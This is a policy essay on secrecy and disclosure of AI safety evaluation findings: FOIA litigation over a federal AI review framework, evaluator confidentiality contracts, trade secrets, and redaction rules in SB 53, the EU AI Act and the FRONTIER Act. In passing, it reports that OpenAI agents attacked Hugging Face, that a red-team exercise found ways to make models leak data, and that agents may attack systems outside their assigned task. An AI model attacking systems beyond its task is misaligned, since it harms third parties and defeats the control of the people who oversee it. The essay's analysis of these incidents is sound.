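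### Protect Democracy's request and the refusal

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked for records about the framework and GOLD EAGLE from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Treasury, the White House science office and the export control bureau. Protect Democracy (2026) expected some documents to mix secret and harmless material, and asked the agencies to say how much of each such document they could not disclose and how the withheld material was spread through it.

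It also asked for a fast answer. On 17 August the cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". The Office of the National Cyber Director (2026) reported that from April to June it received 13 requests, processed 110 and still had a backlog of 144. At that pace it would need about four months to clear the backlog. Developers could put several more models through the review in that time.

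Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) asked the court to order the agencies to finish searching for the records by 15 September and to release them or justify withholding them by the end of the month. It argued in part that other people had to make decisions without the information, including California legislators voting on AI standards and investors committing money under rules they couldn't see.

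The two sides then reached an agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a joint filing on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for companies taking part in GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both schemes.

The government answered on 30 October that it would release nothing. The fullest account is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from a small news blog that examined the government's letter and its index, both of which Protect Democracy has posted on its site. The agencies had found 30 records totalling 60 pages:

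- **The framework.** Seven pages dated 31 July, withheld under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5.
- **A draft executive order on AI security.** Seven pages dated 24 May, withheld under Exemption 5. The government gave this as the record on legal authority.
- **Messages to AI developers naming trusted partners.** 28 records totalling 46 pages, withheld under Exemptions 1, 3 and 4.

The index contained no record of the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. The agencies also claimed that they could not reasonably separate any part of the 60 pages for release. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November.

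Exemption 1 may well cover parts of the framework, such as a description of how the NSA tests a model. It is less likely to cover every sentence, because Trump's published order already describes the 30 days of access and the selection of trusted partners. A judge could check this by reading the framework, which is seven pages long.

For Exemption 3, the government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information that others share with the government about cyber threats and defences. Officials wrote the framework, so the Act seems unlikely to cover the whole document, though it might cover passages based on what companies told them.

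The government invoked three privileges under Exemption 5, which protect lawyers' advice, internal deliberation and presidential communications. The deliberative privilege normally protects advice given before a decision, but the framework was the decision. The presidential communications privilege is a stronger ground because it can cover final documents and courts have treated it as harder to overcome. CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege* describes a separate case over a legal memo on boat strikes, in which a judge rejected the other two privileges but was still considering the presidential one.

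In *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), however, a judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid. The White House had distributed the directive widely within the government as policy to follow, and the judge ruled that the privilege could not be used to keep it as secret law. Officials have shown the AI framework to companies outside the government, which should make the privilege harder to claim. But if the framework really is classified, Exemption 1 alone would be enough to withhold it, and the precedent wouldn't help.

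According to the government, the names of the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists that companies had supplied for national security purposes. A competitor could use such a list, and so could a thief looking for somewhere to steal a powerful model. These specific harms would justify withholding the names under most harm-based rules, but not withholding the criteria officials used to approve the partners.

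### From "unclassified" in August to classified in October

The claim under Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with the White House official's remark on 3 August, which Protect Democracy took as an acknowledgement that the framework was not classified. Bot Mutiny quotes the government as claiming in the October letter that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". That wording does not exactly match any of the three classification levels, since Secret requires "serious" damage and Top Secret requires "exceptionally grave" damage.

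The official may have been wrong or speaking loosely, or may have meant that only certain passages of the framework were classified, in which case the agencies ought to be able to release the rest. Someone may also have classified the framework after the remark. Executive Order 13526 permits officials to classify a document even after a member of the public has requested it, as long as the document was never properly released. But they must do this one document at a time, with the involvement or direction of the agency's head, deputy head or senior classification official.

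At the meeting on 4 August, officials showed the framework to people from the companies. Officials may normally show classified information only to people who have a clearance, have signed a nondisclosure agreement and need to know it. If everyone from the companies met those conditions, the framework could have been classified all along. If not, either it was unclassified at the time or officials broke the rules. A court could ask who classified the framework and when, without revealing anything about cyberattacks.

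An anonymous remark to reporters probably won't decide the case, because courts rarely treat one as an official disclosure. It is more revealing as a statement of policy, because it amounts to a third approach to secrecy, in which the government withholds a document without marking it or claiming that release would do harm. Freedom of information law exists largely to prevent this, but it takes effect only when someone requests the document.

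### Withholding without classification

NIST had already kept safety findings from the public without classifying them. In October 2024 it helped run a two-day red-teaming exercise at a computer security conference in Arlington, Virginia, where a few dozen researchers attacked several AI systems, including Meta's language model Llama. They found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, for example by leaking personal data. They also found that some categories in NIST's own guidance on AI risks were too vague to use in a test. Will Knight described the exercise in WIRED's *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety* (2025).

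NIST wrote a report but did not publish it. Anonymous sources told Knight that it was one of several AI documents NIST held back because it feared a clash with the incoming Trump administration. If so, the decision was unrelated to the risk of helping attackers. The testers could have removed any reusable attacks and still told companies which parts of the guidance didn't work. One participant told Knight that publication would have helped others learn how to apply the guidance.

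Testing agreements can also limit public oversight. NIST had earlier agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service noted that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

In one respect, withholding a report informally is worse for the public than classifying it. The limits on classification, such as the expiry date and the ban on using it to hide embarrassment, don't apply to a manager who never releases an unclassified report, or to a White House office that tells CAISI to stop publishing.

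An unclassified report is easier to make public in other ways, however. A requester can sue for it, and the agency can't rely on Exemption 1. The agency might claim that an unfinished draft was internal advice, but it would then have to foresee harm to its deliberations, and wanting to avoid a quarrel with new political leaders does not obviously qualify. The federal whistleblower statute might also protect an employee who gave the report to a newspaper.

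### What outsiders could check

The table compares what four groups could learn about the government's AI reviews in two cases. In the first, officials have classified the framework and all test results. In the second, they may withhold only information that would do specific damage. Deployers are organisations that use a developer's model in their own products or services.

| Who | If the marking decides | If harm decides |
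|---|---|---|
| Congress | Officials' accounts in closed briefings, which members can't discuss openly | The rules and conclusions in public hearings, and the methods in private |
| Courts | Whether the classification was proper, with heavy deference to officials | Whether releasing each part would do damage |
| Deployers | What a developer is willing and allowed to tell them | Whether officials reviewed a model, and their main conclusion |
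| The public | The executive order and occasional remarks | The framework's terms and how officials choose trusted partners |

Congress is in a better position than the others because agencies cannot use the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions to withhold information from it. A committee can demand the framework whatever a court decides in the Protect Democracy case. But the committee's majority must be willing to insist, and the members who most wanted answers in 2026 were in the minority. That will change when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

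Secret briefings are especially weak as oversight of AI because few members of Congress can judge a cyber evaluation themselves, and classification rules bar them from showing it to an independent expert who has no clearance. In 2026, lawmakers also had to decide whether to extend the legal protections for companies that share cyber information with the government. According to Protect Democracy, a senior official had admitted that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without these protections. Members who had not seen GOLD EAGLE's terms could not tell whether the protections were too generous.

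The choice of rule may matter less in court than the table suggests. A judge who defers to officials about whether a document is properly classified will probably defer to them about harm too. In practice, a harm-based rule helps mainly by requiring the agency to review the document part by part. This makes it harder to withhold a general statement of the rules just because it appears next to a sensitive test method.

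Deployers have the most immediate use for the results. A hospital about to install an AI agent on its network would want to know whether government testers had seen the same model attack systems outside its assigned task, but it wouldn't need to know the testers' methods. Britain's AISI publishes that kind of result for some models, so American deployers can sometimes rely on its tests, provided it had access to the model and tested for the relevant behavior.

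The public's main interest is whether the government uses its power fairly. Protect Democracy warned that without seeing the rules, nobody could tell whether some companies or countries got early access to powerful models through favouritism. It had no proof of this, and a classified framework may be fair. Published criteria would let a rejected company show that officials had ignored them.

Even a harm-based rule would not guarantee publication. It would limit what officials can withhold or punish others for releasing, but it would not require anyone to write a public report. If the White House left CAISSI's results unpublished, people would still have to request each one, wait for an answer and perhaps sue. For the public to get regular, timely reports, Congress would have to require the centre to publish its conclusions by a deadline and explain any omissions.

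## Company confidentiality and what outside evaluators may publish

Freedom of information law applies to government agencies, not to the companies that hold most AI safety findings. What the public learns from an outside evaluator depends mainly on the evaluator's contract with the company and on the few statutes that require developers to publish.

### How a confidentiality clause works

An evaluator usually signs a non-disclosure agreement before testing starts. The agreement defines "confidential information", often as everything non-public that the evaluator receives or learns during the work, even if it isn't marked confidential. The usual exceptions are information that was already public, that the evaluator already knew, or that the evaluator worked out independently. The evaluator may not publish any other confidential information without the company's consent. In practice, the evaluator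 sends the company a draft and the company strikes out what it considers confidential. If the evaluator publishes the material anyway, the company can end the engagement, sue for damages or ask a court to block publication.

This is a category-based rule, and what it restricts depends on how the clause defines confidential information. If the clause covers only what the company hands over, the evaluator can publish the example report's conclusion and scores but not the company's description of its safety filters. If it covers everything the evaluator learns, even the conclusion alone is as confidential as the working attack.

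Harm matters mainly when a court chooses a remedy. Damages depend on the loss that the company can prove, and an American federal judge normally considers the public interest before blocking publication. A company that sued over the conclusion alone might therefore win very little. But few evaluators would want to test this, because the company can stop inviting them. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

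### Trade secrets

Trade secret law can give a company a further claim. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it. Danger to the public is not part of this definition.

As a result, the law may protect harmless parts of the example report better than dangerous ones. The methods that got the best performance out of the model would probably qualify as trade secrets, since a competitor could use them to improve its own product. The working attack could be extremely dangerous but have little commercial value. It is less clear whether the conclusion would qualify. American courts have sometimes protected knowledge of what doesn't work, because it saves a competitor the cost of finding out, so a developer could claim that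 a failed safety test is a trade secret. But publishing the conclusion would hurt the developer mainly by worrying its customers, rather than by giving a competitor something to use.

Anyone may discover a trade secret independently or by studying a product they obtained lawfully. A researcher who found the same attack by testing the public version of the model would not have misappropriated a secret, though they might have broken the company's terms of use. An evaluator who learned of the attack from the company in confidence doesn't have that freedom.

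The criminal offence of stealing trade secrets does consider harm, but only harm to the secret's owner. A prosecutor must prove that the accused meant someone other than the owner to profit from the secret, and intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. A tester who published a warning from which nobody profited would be hard to convict.

18 U.S.C. 1833(b) provides the immunity mentioned earlier for telling a government official or a lawyer about a suspected violation in confidence. The official can be federal, state or local, and the immunity also covers disclosures in court documents filed under seal. Companies must mention the immunity in confidentiality contracts with employees and individual contractors. A company that fails to do so can't recover extra damages or legal fees under the Act from the person it didn't notify.

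This immunity does not cover dangers that break no law, and it has two other gaps for AI evaluators. It protects individuals, and an evaluation organisation may not count as one. It also applies to liability under trade secret law but does not mention claims for breach of contract.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI sought from evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported that both companies had privately sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still seeking strict editorial control as of 5 October. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators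 seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

The companies said they worried that evaluators working in their offices could take proprietary information to competitors. One source said the parties had discussed having company staff observe the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Both measures address this worry more directly than control over the published text does. However, employees may speak less freely in front of a colleague, and there are few qualified evaluators to share between companies.

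Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. But with new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

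The account relies on unnamed sources, but these replies confirm part of it. A right to approve a new evaluator's report is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. That right could matter soon, because Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator under the new commitment and had not settled how Faculty would report its findings. OpenAI's position is closer to what it promised, but how close depends on how it defines "confidential".

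Reuters also saw a contract with language that AI companies already use with some evaluators, which can bar them from publishing confidential information in their reports without the company's consent. Another source with knowledge of past dealings said that information companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. A company that decides what counts as confidential can't use such a term to rewrite a conclusion, but it can remove the evidence and leave the conclusion looking unsupported.

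More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The White House accord that AI executives signed in late September included independent evaluation but did not specify how it should work. Without a law or an agreed standard, evaluators have to negotiate these terms with the companies they evaluate.

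### What readers of the Hugging Face report did not see

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conducted an outside investigation of OpenAI's agents and their attack on Hugging Face, published as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They were free to describe the general scope and terms of their engagement, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information without having to show that publication would harm anyone. OpenAI's right to redact therefore depended only on the category of information.

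OpenAI used the power sparingly, as far as an outsider can tell. The table lists omissions that the investigators disclosed, all but the last of which they attributed to intellectual property (IP).

| What they left out | What readers got |
|---|---|
| Most of the 100-plus verbatim excerpts of agents' reasoning in the private version | Up to 30 verbatim excerpts, and paraphrases marked with brackets |
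| Context on how OpenAI trained and used the main model | A note that OpenAI had removed it |
| Some quantitative detail | A note that OpenAI had removed it |
| Part of one agent's name | A placeholder |
| How the investigators adjusted their timestamps for system resets | The results of accuracy tests |
| Search terms naming other companies' services that nobody had publicly linked to the attack | The other search terms |

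The limit on verbatim excerpts probably matters most. The investigators used the agents' reasoning to work out why the agents had attacked Hugging Face, and readers can't check a paraphrase of that reasoning without the original text. Developers have a commercial reason to keep this text private, since a competitor could train a model on large amounts of it, but a few dozen more excerpts would presumably have helped very little.

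According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. This is useful because readers could not otherwise know whether the redactions hid a serious problem. But it is still the investigators' own judgement, and Wijk and colleagues were open about the pressures on it. METR, where two of them worked, depends on good relationships with developers. They knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their substantive conclusions and had taken no payment, although they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

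The agreed scope may have kept more from the public than the redactions did, because it limited what the investigators could look for. They had seven questions to answer, one of which OpenAI had added. They did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would be adequate.

### How much to disclose

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, Charnock and colleagues compare four levels of public disclosure.

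| Level | What the public learns | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not even that the review took place | Least risk of exposing secrets or weaknesses, so developers are more willing to take part | No public pressure to fix serious problems |
| A statement | The developer, purpose and dates | Some assurance that a review happened | Readers may mistake the review for a clean result |
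| A summary report | Scope, access, main findings, limitations and recommendations | Quicker to prepare and check for secrets | Outsiders can't assess the evidence, and the two sides may argue over what to include |
| A detailed report | The above, plus methods, evidence and open questions | Outsiders can check the reasoning, and other developers can learn from it | More work, more risk of exposing secrets, and longer arguments over redactions |

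They recommend a detailed report at least every quarter, followed by a public response from the developer. They suggest, for example, that there could be pressure to leave a near miss out of a summary because it caused no actual harm, even if it revealed an important weakness.

A contract for either kind of report could include an exit clause that lets the developer block all the findings, leaving only the review's purpose and dates to be disclosed. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company withhold the promised report when the results are worst. Charnock and colleagues want a guarantee that developers can't block publication.

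The narrow redaction rights they favour resemble Amodei's proposal, under which a developer could remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Security sensitivity is close to a harm test, while the other three grounds are mostly categories. The ban on removing findings because they are unfavourable depends on the developer's purpose, much like the American ban on classifying information to prevent embarrassment. It has the same weakness, because a finding that would drive customers away is both unfavourable and commercially sensitive.

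Some earlier reviews had better terms. METR published a broader report on risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI without needing the companies' approval, even though they had given it non-public information. But METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers could not tell which passages had lost evidence.

### Deeper access brings more secrets

An evaluator who wants to publish freely may have to accept less access. A January 2026 paper by Charnock and colleagues sets out three levels of external access for dangerous capability evaluations. The examples of leaks in the table come from the paper's discussion of what each type of access could reveal.

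| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might suit | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | The model's answers and minimal technical information | A minor update or a low-risk model | Dangerous answers from a version without refusals, if the developer provides one |
| AL2 | Some of the model's internal data and substantial information | A significant jump in capability | Clues to the model's size and design |
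| AL3 | Full access, including the ability to retrain the model, and comprehensive information | A step change in capability, or when the results will decide a release | Ways round the safeguards, or the model itself |

Under a broad confidentiality clause, the company can redact more at each step up this scale. An AL1 evaluator's report contains mostly the evaluator's own prompts and results, but an AL3 evaluator may reach a much more reliable conclusion using evidence that the company never allows them to publish. According to the paper, developers can limit leaks by other means, such as letting evaluators run analyses without holding a copy of the model, logging what they open, and keeping the most sensitive documents in a reading room. These controls protect secrets during the work, so the company has less reason to demand wide control over the report.

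### Laws that require publication but allow redaction

Some laws require or encourage developers to publish safety information while letting them withhold parts of it. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act are in force, and the EU also has a voluntary code of practice that helps developers comply with the Act. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would set national rules. All four texts base what developers may withhold partly on the category of information and partly on the harm that disclosure could cause.

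| Text | Grounds based on category | Grounds based on harm | Who receives the full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Trade secrets; information that other laws keep secret | Damage to cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Nobody automatically |
| AI Act, Article 78 | Trade secrets, confidential business information, classified information | Damage to security, inspections or legal proceedings | The article governs information that regulators already hold |
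| EU code of practice | Sensitive commercial information | Weaker safety or security measures | The EU's AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act | Trade secrets; information that other laws keep secret; on a broad reading, risk-prevention mechanisms | Damage to cybersecurity, public safety or national security | A Commerce Department official |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety plan, or framework, and a report on each major new model. Any redaction must be "necessary" to protect one of the interests listed in the law or to comply with another law. The developer must describe and justify the redaction in the published version, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must also keep the redacted text for five years, so investigators can look for the original if they later suspect abuse. But the developer alone makes the first decision, and it can redact a trade secret, which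 must have commercial value but need not endanger the public if disclosed.

If a developer documents little about its safety practices, it has little to redact. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria and found a median score of 18%, with many commitments too vague for outsiders to check. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1m each time a developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation.

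Article 78 of the AI Act restricts what regulators and others who help apply the Act may reveal, including any independent expert the European Commission appoints to test a model. It protects trade secrets as a category, except in cases covered by Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive. Those cases include exercising freedom of expression, and revealing misconduct or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. An expert who exposed a developer's illegal conduct might be covered by the second of these, but one who revealed only that a lawful model was dangerous would probably have to rely on freedom of expression.

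Developers that sign the code of practice must give the AI Office their frameworks and model reports. They publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information or anything that would make safety or security measures less effective. The working attack in the example report could be removed if it showed how to get past a safeguard, but the conclusion should stay in the summary if other companies need it to reduce the risk.

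The FRONTIER Act would go further than either. Developers with revenues above $5bn and AI spending above $10bn over three years would have to hire a licensed evaluator to assess them at least every six months. The evaluator would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it before officials read it. Within 30 days, the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy. It could redact only as "reasonably necessary" to protect the listed interests or personal privacy, and would have to describe and justify each redaction.

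The bill's most doubtful ground for redaction is the protection of a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". This is a harm test if it covers only details that would help someone defeat a safeguard, but if it covers anything about safeguards, a developer could remove the finding that its safeguards had failed. The Attorney General, participating state attorneys general and the responsible Commerce official could challenge an overbroad redaction, and the Commerce official would have 30 days to review it. Evaluators and members of the public could not challenge a redaction. The bill would also exempt assessment reports held by officials from freedom of information requests, whether or not releasing them would cause harm.

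Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, argued that the audits proposed in the discussion draft that preceded the bill could put companies' trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The risk is real, because a government database of full safety reports would be an attractive target for thieves. The bill partly addresses this objection by letting developers impose narrowly tailored security and confidentiality rules on evaluators, and by requiring secure methods for submitting reports.

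Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with Democratic support, and in September he hoped for a committee hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The office of his Democratic partner, Lori Trahan, said the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Under SB 53, a developer can keep the text it redacts in its own files, but under the FRONTIER Act a federal official would receive the full version.

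## Rules that combine classification and harm

Few secrecy laws depend only on a document's category or only on the harm its release would do. Section 793 treats a marking as evidence of harm, and SB 53 lets developers redact both trade secrets and details that would endanger the public. Lawmakers could also combine the two deliberately, using any of six designs that have at least a partial precedent. A legislature could adopt several together, because some change what triggers secrecy while others change how long it lasts, who can overrule it or whom it binds.

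### A short list of deemed harm

In the first design, a statute makes it a crime to disclose a few named kinds of information, even without proof of damage. For all other information, the prosecutor has to prove harm, regardless of its classification marking. Blight's proposal for Australia works this way. An AI version might list only working attacks on unfixed software. An official who posted layer D of the example report could not use a lack of damage as a defense, but one who disclosed only the conclusion could.

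Executive Order 13526 contains a very short list of this kind, although it governs how long old records stay classified, not criminal punishment. After 50 years, an agency can normally keep a record classified only if it would reveal a human intelligence source or key design concepts of a weapon of mass destruction. ISOO's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP)* records a 2026 decision to keep a 1963 telegram secret because it concerned human intelligence. A cyberattack would not belong on a list of secrets meant to last more than 50 years.

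The start of a "working attack" is also hard to define. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI models, divides the work on each of 430 software flaws into three phases: analysing the flaw, writing a proof of concept that demonstrates it, and writing an exploit that an attacker could use. It scores a model's answer by how much the answer reduces the work left before someone could misuse the flaw. A statute that listed only finished exploits would miss a proof of concept that a skilled attacker could turn into an exploit in an afternoon, but listing analysis as well would cover much ordinary security research. The benchmark's scoring suggests a better definition, based on how much work remains, though a court would need expert evidence to apply it.

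Lists also tend to grow, since an agency that fears a leak will usually want its own work included. The Australian government declined to narrow its broad category of intelligence information. Outside review can narrow such lists. In 2019 an American appeals panel examined 23 agencies' lists of information exempt from automatic declassification. According to the National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019), the panel asked what damage releasing each item would do and whether the item's description was specific. The review significantly narrowed the Defense Department's power to withhold old records on foreign relations grounds.

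### A marking that the accused can rebut

A legislature could instead presume that disclosing a Secret document does harm, and let the accused show otherwise. For instance, an official charged with leaking the example report's conclusion could call an expert to testify that it helped no attacker.

English judges have limited this kind of presumption in criminal trials. In *R v Keogh* (2007), prosecutors accused David Keogh, a Cabinet Office official, of leaking a record of talks between Tony Blair and George W. Bush. The Official Secrets Act 1989 appeared to require him to prove that he had no reason to believe the disclosure would be damaging. The Court of Appeal held that this would conflict with the presumption of innocence. Keogh only had to raise evidence of this defence, and the prosecution then had to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

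That case concerned the defendant's knowledge, not the harm. But if courts treated a presumption of harm the same way, it would help prosecutors very little, because once the accused produced a credible expert, the two sides would have the argument about damage that the presumption was meant to avoid.

A presumption that releasing a classified document would cause harm can be stronger against someone who merely requests the document than against someone prosecuted for disclosing it, because the requester doesn't risk prison. American judges already come close to applying such a presumption when they defer to officials' statements about classified records. But requesters then have to argue about a document they have never read. If the presumption lapsed after six months unless an official renewed it with fresh reasons, the agency would at least have to justify continued secrecy. This limit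 would also suit findings that become outdated as quickly as AI scores do.

### Publishing the conclusion and withholding the method

Intelligence agencies already split their reports so that more people can use them. One part, called a tear-line, gives the report's substance without revealing sources, methods or operational details. The rules are in *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued in 2012 and still includes among its *Intelligence Community Directives*. Agencies must normally attach a tear-line to any report that contains information about a threat, and the tear-line must be consistent with the full report. If a recipient asks for a further tear-line, the agency generally has seven days to answer, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, and it must justify a refusal.

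The rule for raw reports of domestic threats is especially relevant to AI. If such a report identifies an American target or a method of attack, the agency must attach an unclassified tear-line stating how credible the source is. An equivalent text for the example report might give the conclusion, the success rate, and the main reason to doubt the result, which is that the mock network had no active defenders.

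Most tear-lines go to people who need the information for their work rather than to the public, and the directive calls for a lower classification only "when possible". Agencies may also leave out some categories entirely, including counterintelligence and information that a foreign government supplied with restrictions. If an agency refuses a request, the appeal goes to the head of the same agency. Only an agency head can take an unresolved dispute to the Director of National Intelligence, and a hospital has no access to this process.

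DualChem, a chemistry benchmark released in October 2026, is a public example of a split, since Scale AI announced the results but withheld the questions. Scale, which builds tests and training data for AI, developed the benchmark with CAISSI and tested about 30 models. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it has 600 questions about chemistry that could serve good or bad purposes. Models were typically right about half the time, and the best reached about 67%. They usually answered questions even when they identified them as potentially dangerous.

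Scale's stated reason was to protect the integrity of the test, since models learn the answers to widely circulated tests. Some of the questions might also help someone make a dangerous substance, but Scale did not base its decision on that risk. A harm-based rule that counted only injury to the public might therefore fail to protect DualChem's harmless questions, even though publishing them would make later results less reliable. Lawmakers who want to protect tests should list test integrity as a separate interest.

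Outsiders still learned from DualChem, without seeing its questions, that models don't reliably refuse requests they judge to be risky. But they can't check whether the questions were realistic or the grading was fair. MLCommons asked its readers for similar trust, although it let authorised auditors see the withheld material. The H5N1 board found that arranging such access can be the hardest part. When a report is split into a public summary and private evidence, someone outside the testing team needs to confirm that the two match, especially if the summary is reassuring.

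### Time limits

Software researchers commonly set a deadline for how long a flaw stays confidential. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to the software's owner and agrees to wait, customarily for 90 days, before publishing it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, publishes at 90 days if the owner has not fixed the flaw. If the owner fixes it in time, the team normally waits another 30 days so that users can install the update. In 2025 the team also began a trial of announcing the affected company and product about a week after reporting a flaw, without technical details. Together, these practices are close to releasing layer A within days and layer D after a fix.

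The deadline works because the finder can publish when it expires. An evaluator who has signed a broad non-disclosure agreement can't, so a customary 90-day deadline would change little at an AI company unless the contract gave the evaluator the right to publish afterward.

Automatic declassification leaves publication to the government and is much slower. The main deadline is 25 years, but exemptions can keep records secret past 50 or 75 years. ISOO (2026) issued a new list of approved exemptions in August. Declassified records may still be unavailable. The National Coalition for History reported that at the end of 2006 the National Archives held about 400 million declassified pages that needed more processing before the public could read them.

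The usual 90-day deadline for disclosing software flaws is based on the assumption that somebody can fix them. In 2017 Project Zero told chip makers about Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor design. Nobody could replace the world's chips, and software updates only reduced the risk from Spectre. The companies and researchers kept the details quiet for about seven months while they prepared those updates.

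Weaknesses in AI models can be harder still to fix. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can retrain it, add filters or withdraw it, but nobody can correct every copy of an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A model's ability to attack networks comes from skills that also make it useful to programmers, so it is not a flaw in the usual sense.

If no fix is coming, publishing a finding in full at a deadline gives attackers the method without giving defenders anything to install. But the lack of a fix is also a reason to publish the conclusion sooner, since users can protect themselves only by changing how they use the model or by strengthening their own networks. For these findings, the conclusion should be published by the deadline, but publishing the attack method should require a new decision at that point. The reviewer could then check whether freely available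 models had become as capable, in which case secrecy might no longer protect much.

### An independent body for disputes

ISCAP is the best-documented example of a body that can overrule an agency's decision to keep its own information classified. The National Archives figures below show how it decided appeals from people who had asked agencies to declassify documents.

| Period | Documents decided | Declassified in full | Declassified in part | Classification upheld |
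|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2019 | 3,168 | 998 (32%) | 1,367 (43%) | 803 (25%) |
| Fiscal year 2018 | 145 | 55 (38%) | 57 (39%) | 33 (23%) |
| Fiscal year 2019 | 88 | 22 (25%) | 25 (28%) | 41 (47%) |

Over the whole period, the panel released all or part of about three-quarters of the documents that agencies had wanted to keep secret. This shows that a second reader often disagrees with the agency, but not that three-quarters of all markings are wrong. People appeal when they expect to win, and many of the records are decades old, so an official may have been right to classify them originally. FAS concluded that it was valuable to give declassification authority to someone outside the agency that produced the secret.

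The panel's independence is limited because its members come from the Defense, Justice and State departments, the National Archives, ODNI and the National Security Council, and the CIA joins when its own information is at issue. But the panel decides by majority, so the agency that wants to keep a secret can lose the vote. Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) praised the panel's fairness but found that its example had not appreciably changed some agencies' practices. In August, ISOO (2026) issued procedures that address this by requiring agencies to update their classification guides after each ruling. One successful appeal could then correct an overbroad guide entry for all later reports.

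The panel's main weakness is that it is slow. It decided 24 appeals in fiscal year 2019 and ended the year with 1,286 waiting, which would take more than 50 years to clear at that pace. In August 2026 it released 38 documents in an appeal numbered 2008. Under the new procedures, if an agency ignores a request for a year and the requester appeals, the panel can return the case to the agency, which then has another year to make its first decision. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would double about five times in those two years.

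Government testers have a somewhat better route, because the panel gives priority to challenges from people with authorised access. In 2019 the panel said these challenges were comparatively rare. Members of the public use the panel very unevenly. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) found that a small group of researchers dominated its appeals, which is understandable because few people other than historians can wait long enough for a decision.

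Congress can sometimes intervene in disputes with the executive branch over disclosure. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* explains that the House intelligence committee can refer a disputed disclosure to the full House, and that Congress can order a declassification review by statute, as it did for information on the September 11 attacks. Neither route is practical for a routine test result. A panel for AI safety findings would need technical staff and a deadline of days. The tear-line rules suggest that such a deadline is realistic when the reviewer only has to clear a short conclusion.

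### Stricter rules for insiders

The sixth design applies a category-based rule to people with clearances and a harm-based rule to everyone else, as Australia's 2026 bill partly would. People with clearances have agreed to the restrictions, and they can challenge a bad marking without breaking the law. A journalist who receives a document hasn't agreed to the restrictions, has no such way to challenge the marking, and may not know why the document is classified.

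The rule for insiders also limits outsiders, because journalists depend on insiders for information. A reporter's freedom to print the example report's conclusion is of little use if a tester risks prison for revealing it. But an outsider who posts the working attack before anyone uses it can escape a rule that requires actual harm. A short list of restricted material that included working attacks and applied to everyone would close that gap without restricting the rest of the report.

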